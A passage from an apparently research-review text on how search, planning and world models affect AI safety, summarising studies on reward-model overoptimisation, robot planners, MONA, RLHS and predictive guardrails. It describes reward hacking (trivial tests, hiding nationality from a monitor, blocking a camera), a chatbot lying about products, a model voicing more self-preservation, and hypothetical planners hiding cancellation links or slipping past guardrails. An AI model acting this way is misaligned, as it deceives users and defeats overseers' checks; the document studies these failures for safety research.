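An unsafe answer can win because no safe answer got through the filter, or because it outscored the safe ones that did. With 256 candidates, an unsafe answer won for lack of a safe alternative in 1.6% of cases under both reward models. One won by outscoring safe answers in 11.7% of cases under Beaver and 5.3% under Skywork. So more search made this system more or less dangerous depending on the scorer. This is good evidence that the scorer sets the direction of the effect, although both scorers read only text and the final judge was an imperfect model.

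A scorer's average accuracy is a poor predictor of the problem. In an invented example from Wachi and colleagues, 39% of candidates are safe, 1% are unsafe but able to pass the filter, and 60% cannot pass. The unsafe answers deserve much lower scores on average, but the scorer's errors on them are five times as large. With one candidate, 2.3% of the answers that pass are unsafe. When the scorer picks the best of 8,192 candidates, 99.96% of its picks are unsafe. Such a batch contains only about 80 unsafe answers, but the one the scorer overrates most scores far above the best of some 3,200 safe ones.

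They also tried sampling from the well-scored answers instead of always taking the top one. This limits how strongly the search can favour unsafe answers that score well, but it can't remove them. With Skywork as the scorer, it did worse than ordinary best-of-N, and 8.7% of the selected answers were unsafe, because the answers Skywork scored highest tended to be safe.

### Robots that simulate their next move

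Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, ran a similar test on a search over predicted states. They used $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of movements. At each decision, the controller generates $N$ sequences. A physics simulator predicts the outcome of each over five time steps, and a program scores the outcomes, weighting progress and safety equally. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence for five steps, and then the process repeats.

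The 60 task cases came from 20 instructions at three levels of difficulty, such as putting an apple on a plate without touching nearby obstacles or a simulated human hand. The researchers ran each case ten times for every setting, with $N$ at 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 75. The "real" robot was also a simulation, so they could give the verifier either an exact copy of the robot's world or a flawed one. They introduced three flaws separately: random errors of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly to commands, and an arm that responded too strongly.

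| Simulator and tasks | Candidates | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, all 60 cases | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| Flawed, all 60 cases, three flaws pooled | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Arm too strong, hardest human-safety tasks | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Arm too strong, easiest obstacle tasks | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
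| Arm too weak, placing a banana | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |
| Wrong positions, handing over a soda can | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |

The first two rows are the most reliable. With an accurate simulator, more search more than halved the violations. With a flawed one, more search lost most of that benefit but did not make the robot more dangerous on average. Khattar and colleagues chose the other four rows after seeing the results, because they showed strong effects, and each percentage in the last two rows comes from only ten runs. With 18 runs per case, the human-safety tasks still showed a rise, from 13% to 20%, but the pattern in the obstacle tasks was weaker. The predicted score also fell as $N$ grew in both groups, so they aren't clear cases of search selecting for an inflated score.

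Sometimes the simulator predicts a violation and the program picks the action anyway, because the expected progress outweighs the penalty. At other times the simulator predicts no violation and is wrong. The study's clearest result is that these missed violations became more common as the number of candidates, $N$, grew. To count them, the researchers took saved decisions from 40 of the cases, discarded every candidate with a predicted violation, and chose the remaining one with the most predicted progress. When the simulator had the objects in the wrong positions, this choice was unsafe in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75. The count also rose under the other two flaws, from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one.

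For example, suppose that 2% of candidates would hit an obstacle but appear to miss it because the simulator has put the obstacle in the wrong place. About 10% of batches of five would contain at least one such candidate, compared with 78% of batches of 75. These candidates may also have an advantage over the safe ones, since the shortest path to the plate can run through the obstacle. The filter has already removed the shortcuts that the simulator predicts to be dangerous. The dangerous ones that remain are wrongly predicted to be safe, so no rule that relies on the same predictions can catch them.

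Part of the increase from 95 to 161 may come from which decisions the researchers counted. With five candidates, no action looked safe in 268 decisions, and they left these out. With 75 candidates, every decision had at least one action that looked safe, so none were left out, and the larger count covers situations that were probably riskier from the start.

More search therefore seems to remove violations that the simulator can predict and add violations that it can't. With the flawed simulators, the two effects nearly cancelled out across all 60 cases. Soft best-of-N cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2% with the weak arm and from 9.5% to 7.2% with the strong one. The researchers also tried to learn better weights for safety and progress from saved decisions. With the wrong object positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero because the safety predictions were too unreliable to be useful,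 and violations then rose slightly.

### Planning on a learned reward

Khattar and colleagues put the errors in the world model. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, gave simulated robots an accurate world model and put the errors in the score, a reward model trained on people's preferences between pairs of video clips or recorded movements. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations. It makes 256 noisy variants of that policy's next 20 actions, predicts the outcome of each, and gives variant $i$ a weight of

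$$w_i \propto e^{\hat{J}_i/\lambda},$$

where $\hat{J}_i$ is its predicted score. It executes the first action of the weighted average and plans again. When $\lambda$ is large, all variants count about equally. When $\lambda$ is small, the top one decides almost alone, which Bakshi and Bose call hard search. The number of candidates stays the same, so their experiments vary how strongly the planner selects.

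On a running robot called HalfCheetah, hard search raised performance from 884 to 980 with the true reward but lowered it from 480 to 262 with the learned reward. In another task, a robot arm had to open a drawer, using a reward model trained on one researcher's judgements of 300 pairs. The imitating policy opened the drawer in all ten runs, and the gentlest search did so in all 20. Hard search never opened it in 20 runs, and its score was 76% lower than the imitating policy's.

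Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure how well a scorer ranks the candidates that a search compares. The reward model had agreed with 97% of the human judgements held back for testing. But 55 of the 300 pairs had been too close for the person to call, and a planner that compares 256 slight variations of one plan mostly has to make close calls. Another drawer scorer, trained on 500 artificial labels, got 88% of its test pairs right, yet its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the truth.

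Bakshi and Bose also prove how badly errors can mislead a planner. Let $\hat{\Delta}$ be the gain that the scorer predicts from selecting, compared with picking a candidate at random, and let $\Delta$ be the true gain. If the scorer's error varies across the candidates with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, and the planner spreads its choice evenly over the best $k$ of $N$ plans, then

$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \sigma_e \sqrt{\frac{N}{k} - 1}.$$

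For the single best of 256 plans, the square root is about 16. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best one is only about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, so the planner can guarantee an improvement only if the errors vary less than about a sixth as much as the scores. If it spreads its choice over the best 64 plans, the errors can vary about three quarters as much as the scores. These limits assume the worst case, and real errors are rarely that bad, but they show why hard search needs a much better scorer than gentle search.

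More search did not always hurt. It helped on a window-opening task at every number of labels. With 2,000 artificial labels instead of 500, it also stopped hurting on the drawer task, but not on a plate-sliding task. The most effective remedy was to collect labels from the planner's own attempts. When half of the 500 labels came from these attempts, the hard-search score on the drawer task rose from 504 to 834. Hard search can also fail with a perfect reward. A one-legged hopping robot did worse under it because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and did not predict the robot's falls.

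The same researchers tested plain best-of-N for single actions, with a scorer trained on 500 artificial comparisons. On the drawer task, a single noisy action scored 755 and the best of 16 scored 530. Overoptimisation can therefore set in with far fewer candidates than in Yu and colleagues' arithmetic problems, where choosing among 512 answers lowered performance by about eight percentage points. The robot selects an action at every step, so each run has many points at which a scoring error can lead it into a situation even less well covered by the scorer's training data.

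### Longer reasoning

A language model can also use a larger search budget to write a longer chain of thought. A longer chain need not involve comparing candidates, so its effects are weaker evidence about search. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In the simplest task, the model must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities.

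Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. In another test, models chose their own reasoning length and answered each question five times, and the answers were ranked by length. When the questions included five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest. This doesn't prove that length caused the errors, since a confused model may write more. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and longer reasoning didn't lower accuracy on standard arithmetic tests.

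Training also affects whether longer reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed with longer reasoning, but training that rewarded good reasoning steps made the extra length beneficial. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes more generally that length alone does not improve answers. Extra computation helps if it produces varied attempts and something reliable evaluates them. Otherwise, it may amplify mistakes.

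Miscounting fruit does not involve pursuing a goal, but Gema and colleagues also asked models questions about AI risk. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, while other models showed different patterns. This result covers only one 2025 model's written answers, and the researchers say only that longer reasoning "may" amplify such behaviour. A test of action would give the model a real chance to avoid being switched off and vary how long it reasons first.

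*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to tell goal pursuit from confusion. It divides a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong result, as expected from a system that pursues the wrong objective. Variance is inconsistency from one attempt to the next. If the right answer is 0, a model that always outputs 3 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, while a model that outputs 3 half the time and −3 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have the same total error, but the share due to variance, called error-incoherence, is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

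The paper tests a theory that systems become less coherent as they become more intelligent, meaning that no single goal describes their behaviour well. In an artificial environment, variance made up a growing share of the error as models grew. This suggests incoherence, but the total error may still shrink as variance's share of it grows, and a small remaining bias could still be the dangerous part of the error.

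Selection can also turn incoherence into consistency. If 60% of a model's samples give the same wrong answer, a majority vote over 101 samples gives that answer about 98% of the time. Best-of-N with a flawed scorer has a similar effect when it repeatedly picks the same rare type of answer. A long, wandering chain of thought could therefore make behaviour less consistent while a highly selective search makes it more consistent, so results about one shouldn't be assumed to apply to the other.

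### Mistakes and unwanted aims

Most of these experiments measure error exploitation, in which a search finds candidates that the scorer or simulator is wrong about. Goal-directed risk, however, can be present even when every prediction is right. Improving the world model should show which of the two is present. A robot that hits an obstacle because its simulator put the obstacle in the wrong place will stop hitting it once the simulator is corrected, but the planner that hides a cancellation link to keep customers will hide it more effectively if its model of customers improves.

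By this test, the rise in missed violations in Khattar and colleagues' study is error exploitation. The robot gained nothing from the contact, and an accurate simulator with the same number of candidates made it safer. The actions the robot chose to make progress despite a predicted violation are closer to goal-directed risk. Such actions can occur even with a perfect simulator, and changing the weight on safety would change how often they occur.

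One of Bakshi and Bose's failures is a small case of a planner steering the world towards an outcome nobody wanted. With artificial labels, the robot arm moved into a part of the workspace that no demonstration had visited and stayed there, because the reward model gave that corner a high score. The planner had an accurate simulator, so it correctly predicted where the arm would end up and moved it there to get the score. Harder search made the failure worse. But the simulator contained nobody who might intervene, so the planner had no reason to resist correction.

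None of these studies varies the amount of search in a system whose world model includes an overseer. Researchers could add a simulated person who stops the robot after a violation, and a score that rewards progress but not honesty towards that person. If evasion became more common as $N$ grew from 1 to 75, even with a perfect simulator, more search would be increasing goal-directed risk. If evasion stayed rare with a text scorer at the same values of $N$, the difference would come from what the search scores. The calculation in which 1% of replies weaken oversight predicts both results, but it assumes that the score favours such replies, and an experiment would have to establish that.

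### Limiting actions instead of computing

Rules for AI often use the amount of computing as a measure of danger. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Osogami (2025), in *Position*, argues that such thresholds miss agents whose abilities come mainly from computing done while they run. He also doubts that regulators could simply count that computing too.

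His reasons fit the experiments in this section fairly well. Different search methods get very different results from the same amount of computing, and how results change with more computing depends on the task and the model. Many people may run the same randomised search separately, which raises the chance that one of them finds a harmful loophole even if each uses little computing. An agent may reuse results from an earlier search, so nobody can say where one search ends. An agent may also train itself on the plans its search finds and then be able to produce them without searching.

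Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent takes without human involvement. If experience shows that all sequences of up to $T-1$ actions carry very low risk, an agent may take $T$ in a row, and then a person must step in before it starts another sequence. An action is something with an effect outside the agent, such as a call to another program, so the reasoning that precedes it doesn't count, however long it is. The rule doesn't require anyone to observe the state of the world, which he thinks nobody could do well enough to foresee a catastrophe.

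A limit on sequence length would treat all the search settings in the robot experiments alike, because an episode lasts at most 200 time steps whether the robot considers one candidate or 75. Yet searching with an accurate simulator cut violations by more than half, and searching with a flawed one sometimes increased them. The limit also does little about an adviser that only writes plans, since people carry out the actions. Osogami assumes that designers can exclude any single action that is harmful on its own, but they may struggle to exclude an email with the cancellation link missing, because it looks much like any other email.

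The evidence needed for longer sequences could also be hard to collect. An agent with ten possible actions at each step has ten billion possible sequences of length ten, and testing can cover only a small fraction of them. Osogami warns that an agent might behave well in tests but differently afterwards. He calls the limit a baseline for further research and accepts that it would slow the spread of autonomous agents, which he partly intends.

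Limits are even harder to apply to groups of agents. Osogami suggests counting all the actions in a group as one connected graph, but this requires knowing which agents are working together, and he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. In the Hugging Face incident, each agent could have stayed within its own limit while the group far exceeded it, and a regulator would have had to find the agents' shared message board to know whose actions to count together.

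## Does scoring predicted consequences make a system safer or riskier?

Engineers can use predicted consequences to decide what training should reward, to choose an agent's actions, or to stop an action before the agent takes it. Two experiments published in January 2025 seem to support opposite approaches to training. Models behaved better in one experiment when later consequences had no effect on the reward for an action, and in the other when raters saw the consequences before giving a rating.

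### Rewards that ignore what happens later

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses multi-step hacks, in which an early action leads to reward only because it sets up a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it, so training can find such a plan even if no human would think of it or recognise it.

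MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It strengthens an action $a$ in a situation $s$ only according to

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The rewards that actually arrive later drop out. A model can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways whose point the overseer can see. The aim is close to that of Christiano's approval-directed agents.

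Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that, with each action, the agent has an incentive to influence the current state and rewards, but not later ones. One of those current rewards is the overseer's approval, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods. In one task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model turned a written programming request into ten test cases, then wrote a program to pass them. A language model rated the tests for correctness, but nothing checked whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass, such as a set that all had the same answer. Under MONA, the step that wrote the tests earned no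 reward when the program passed them. The resulting model's programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

In one task, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that the "right" decision always matched nationality, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. For a Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent, it wrote favourably of her low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that she had very little disposable income. Under MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on the results.

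The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still concealed it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third task was a small grid on which an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Each box earned 1 point and each step cost 0.01, so pushing in one box in 8 steps would earn 0.92, while blocking the camera and pushing in both in 20 steps would earn 1.80. An agent optimised one step at a time, with approval computed from a well-behaved policy, did not learn to block the camera, but agents optimised over longer horizons did. With noisier approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though even with a lot of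 noise, some horizons gave good performance without camera blocking.

MONA can discourage good actions whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. AlphaGo's 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts, and an overseer who agreed with them would have given it low approval. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers to its tests. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for the systems of their time, because monitoring and fixing problems as they appeared still worked well enough.

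### Advice rated after the purchase

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort their guess. They propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

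They tested it on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,600 when a suitable product was available for $1,200 got 0.75.

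A large Llama model played the customer, simulated what happened after the purchase and gave the ratings. A smaller Llama chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged a rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. Training on ratings given after the simulated outcome produced a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18. In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none on offer had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the other chatbot said that none did.

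Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways.

| Result for human users | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The simulation did not have to be very accurate. When the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the outcomes, true utility still reached 0.12. The researchers attribute this to the simulator not treating the chatbot's claims as evidence about the product. A false claim of 8K resolution can persuade the customer to buy, but the simulated television still won't have 8K resolution, so although the simulator may make mistakes, the chatbot gains nothing by causing them.

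### Why both results can hold

In MONA, an overseer predicts the consequences of an action, and the model gets no reward for causing them. In Liang and colleagues' method, a simulator works out the consequences, and the chatbot gets a reward if they please the customer, which gives it an incentive to influence what the customer buys. This is harmless in the shopping task because the customer rates the purchase and can see whether it meets the requirement.

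The loan task lacks that protection, because its outcome score rewards discrimination. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing MONA's approval of each summary on the outcome, a loan decision made by a frozen copy of the model. The hacking returned, and the tone of the summaries again indicated the applicant's nationality. Seeing the outcome helps a rater who would otherwise predict it wrongly, but it doesn't fix a score that rewards the wrong outcome.

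The same simulated outcome can train a support assistant to deceive customers or not to, depending on who rates it. Suppose the simulation covers the month after the reply that hides the cancellation link, and the customer finds that she is still paying. Training will discourage hidden links if she rates the outcome, but encourage them if the company rates it by how many customers stayed. Under MONA, a manager who reads the reply may object to the missing link or overlook it. MONA offers no special protection against this deception because all of it fits into one reply.

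A better forecaster doesn't necessarily help the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market. Traders might notice the applicant's nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. The researchers also rank ways of giving approval by how much they depend on outcomes. One of the safest is for overseers to ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. If they wait for the real result before approving, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

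Simulated hindsight also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers $N$ steps, later events can change the comparison between two chatbots by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on each further step and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards for a step. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. It shrinks because the formula counts later harm for less, which may not match how much the customer minds it.

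The two experiments support different remedies for different failures. Testing both remedies on the same task would require a chatbot that can mislead a customer in a single answer and, over several conversations, influence how that customer will judge the result.

Both methods change which behavior training rewards, but not how the system searches at run time. An engineer could put a MONA-trained model inside a planner that simulates a thousand actions and picks the most profitable one. The planner would have the incentives that the training had avoided.

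### Predictions that can veto an action

A world model can also make an agent safer. Most guardrails, the programs that check an agent's actions and block dangerous ones, evaluate an action by how it looks at the moment. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades a computer's main copy of Python to get a project running. The upgrade solves the immediate problem but breaks other software that relied on the old version, and the owner may have to reinstall the system.

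SafePred has a language model predict the consequences before the agent acts. The model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, recent steps, the agent's plan and a list of safety rules. It describes what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the rest of the task, then names the rules that would be broken. A formula turns these into a risk score $r(a)$, and the agent may take only actions in the set

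$$\{a : r(a) \le \tau\},$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. If no proposed action qualifies, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and tries again.

This is a search over predicted states in which the score removes candidates and something else picks among the rest. In the experiments, the agent proposed one action at a time, so the guardrail could only accept it or send it back.

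With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised compliance with the safety rules from 87.0% to 99.0% of tasks on OS-Harm, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages. Task success also rose, from 22.0% to 35.0% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP. HarmonyGuard, which judges actions without predicting later states, reached 93.0% compliance on OS-Harm and 92.9% on WASP, so prediction and replanning together added about five or six percentage points.

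These results are weaker evidence about distant consequences than the Python example suggests. Chen and colleagues classify every WASP attack as a short-term risk. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent complied 93.2% of the time even without a guardrail, which left little room for improvement.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the predictions themselves contribute. They gave four models tasks in a simulated household and in digital workflows with limits on tools and private information. Each model worked without predictions, with an optional prediction tool, and with a guard that blocked actions predicted to be harmful. The same model normally served as both agent and predictor. The table shows scores out of 100 in the digital workflows for the three setups, in that order.

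| Model | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 73.4 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 84.4 → 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 70.1 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 → 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 62.5 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 84.2 → 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 75.1 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 83.3 → 85.2 |

Blocking made all four models safer here, but optional advice lowered safety for two of them. Blocking used about 850,000 tokens per task on average across the models, 6.3 times as many as without predictions.

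With blocking, the share of household runs that finished the task and passed every safety check rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM and slightly for the other two models. Small differences in these results should be read with caution. GPT-5.6 Terra never consulted the optional tool in the household, yet its share was 22.0% with the tool available and 27.5% without it. The predictions can't have caused that drop, so either the offer of a tool changed the model's behaviour or the difference was due to chance.

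The predictions also missed many dangers, especially further ahead. High overall accuracy can hide this. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time but misses every risky action.

### Blocking without a good reason

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use the content of a prediction by corrupting it in five ways. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that a guardrail can improve safety even when the agent isn't using the prediction properly.

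However, four of the five corruptions changed only what accompanied the guard's verdict on an action, such as the explanation, the advice or the risk score, and kept its original judgement of which actions were risky. The gains therefore show that blocking can work without a meaningful explanation, but not that the prediction behind the block was useless. Gemini got worse on both safety and completion under three of these corruptions, which suggests that it used the text.

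Only the fifth corruption reversed the verdicts, so that the guard opposed actions it had predicted to be safe. Qwen then scored 90.1 for safety but 13.7 for task completion, and Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety but 4.7 for completion. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a completion score. A more informative control would block the same share of actions at random. If safety and task completion were as high as with real predictions, the predictions would be adding nothing.

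The researchers also replaced predictions with real results by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen and GLM did slightly worse than with predictions. Knowing the real result of one action doesn't prevent a system from making a mistake several actions later.

The transcripts give clearer evidence of predictions being misused. One agent drafted a compliance report and consulted the predictor before filing it. The predictor found no risk, the agent took this as confirmation, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. In the household, a guard stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and advised it to switch the strip off, but the strip had no switch the agent could operate. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking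 threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

SafePred's gains may be larger because it protected an older agent, often against planted instructions, and used a separate model as the predictor. A separate predictor doesn't guarantee a large gain, though. When Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen as the agent and used Gemini or DeepSeek as the predictor, blocking raised safety by only about three or four points.

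Using a guardrail's verdicts as training rewards would bring back the problem that MONA addresses. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious software, which a scanner catches. If engineers train the agent with penalties from the scanner, it may learn to compress the software so that the scanner no longer recognises it. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

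### Harm that the goal doesn't mention

Even with accurate predictions, a system may harm something that its score leaves out. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise warned in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) that learned world models could make such omissions more common. When engineers write a model by hand, they usually write the goal alongside it and know what the model contains. Someone who gives a goal to a planner with a learned model may not know which facts the model represents, or may expect the planner to fill in common sense.

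They define a side effect as any change a plan causes in the real world that was not explicitly part of the goal. This is broader than the sense used earlier for the congestion caused by the navigation app, because it includes changes that help the planner reach its goal, such as hiding the cancellation link.

In one example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory. Its only goal is to reach the factory, so it takes the direct route, and its oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. If the model represents the oil and where the animals want to go, the planner can clean a few squares and let them pass. A detailed model can therefore make planning safer if the score uses the details.

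Klassen and colleagues describe several penalties that do this without a complete list of harms. One counts how many facts the plan changes, and another counts how many goals it puts out of reach for others. In the cancellation example, a penalty on changes could favour hiding the link, because a subscription that stays active is not a change. A penalty for putting the customer's own goal out of reach would count against hiding the link. The planner expected 0.80 from the reply that hides the link and 0.65 from the best honest reply, so any penalty above 0.15 on the first would make it choose the honest one.

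*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how errors in a world model affect actions. A robot may lose track of an obstacle it can no longer see, predict a clear path, choose that path and then have too little time to stop. Planners tend to make this worse by favouring actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, as in the robot best-of-N study.

Wang and colleagues also point out that a MuZero-style model may leave out a fact that determines which action is safe. A guardrail that relies on the same model will then miss the danger too. The review recommends that the model evaluating behaviour be sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. An agent that checks its own actions with its own predictions lacks this independence.

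### Guardrails inside the planner's goal

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed building AI around a planner in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The planner picks the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Part of the cost is fixed, and learning can't change it. Another part is a trained critic that estimates future costs. In later talks he called the approach "objective-driven AI" and described safety rules as guardrail objectives within the cost. In simplified form, the planner minimises

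$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[C(\hat{s}_t) + \sum_j \lambda_j\, G_j(\hat{s}_t)\Big],$$

where $\hat{s}_t$ is a predicted state, $C$ is the cost of not achieving the task, and each $G_j$ is the cost of breaking a guardrail, with weight $\lambda_j$. A household robot might have a guardrail against moving its arm quickly near people while it holds a knife.

LeCun argues that his planner would be safer than a language model. A language model's safety training covers only some of the prompts that people might write, so a new prompt can get around it. His planner would check every plan against its guardrails before acting, and no prompt could remove them. Designers could also add a guardrail without retraining the whole system. He sees no reason for such a machine to want power, because he attributes the human drive to dominate to evolution, not intelligence.

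If LeCun is right, planning over predicted states can make a system safer, because it gives designers a place to put the rules. Chen and colleagues' results partly support this, since their guardrail also tests predicted consequences against explicit rules. But LeCun's paper proposes a design and reports no experiments on guardrails.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already argued against relying on prohibitions. He expects a sufficiently intelligent machine that has an incentive to bring something about to find a way around whatever rules people write, much as companies do with tax law. Suppose the company adds a guardrail against replies without a cancellation link. The planner might find a reply that puts the link in pale grey type at the bottom, with a predicted 0.78 chance of keeping the customer. That reply satisfies the guardrail and scores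 higher than the honest reply's 0.65. The more replies the planner considers, the more likely it is to find one like this.

LeCun compares guardrails to the laws that govern people, and he expects engineers to improve them through testing, as they did with jet engines. Improving them this way works best when failures are visible and people can recover from them. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it will keep working once systems find strategies that their overseers can't recognise as harmful.

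In a 2023 essay on LeCun's paper, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes raised the more basic objection that nobody knows how to write a fixed cost that would make a system care about people, and that the trained critic might learn something other than its designers intended. A rule about an arm's speed is easy to code, but a rule against harming people needs a component that recognises harm in a predicted state, and that component will probably have to be learned. The planner would then search for plans that a learned scorer rates as harmless, which is the same arrangement that failed when the robot arm had to open a drawer.

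Guardrails are also hard to weight. If a guardrail's weight is too low, the planner will break the rule whenever doing so helps the task enough. If every guardrail is absolute, the planner may find no acceptable plan, or may stop doing useful work because it wrongly predicts violations. Researchers could test LeCun's proposal by keeping the guardrails fixed, increasing the number of plans the system compares, and having people who don't know the guardrails judge the chosen plans for harm. If the plans kept passing the guardrails while the judges found more harm in them, the larger search would be finding more loopholes in the guardrails.
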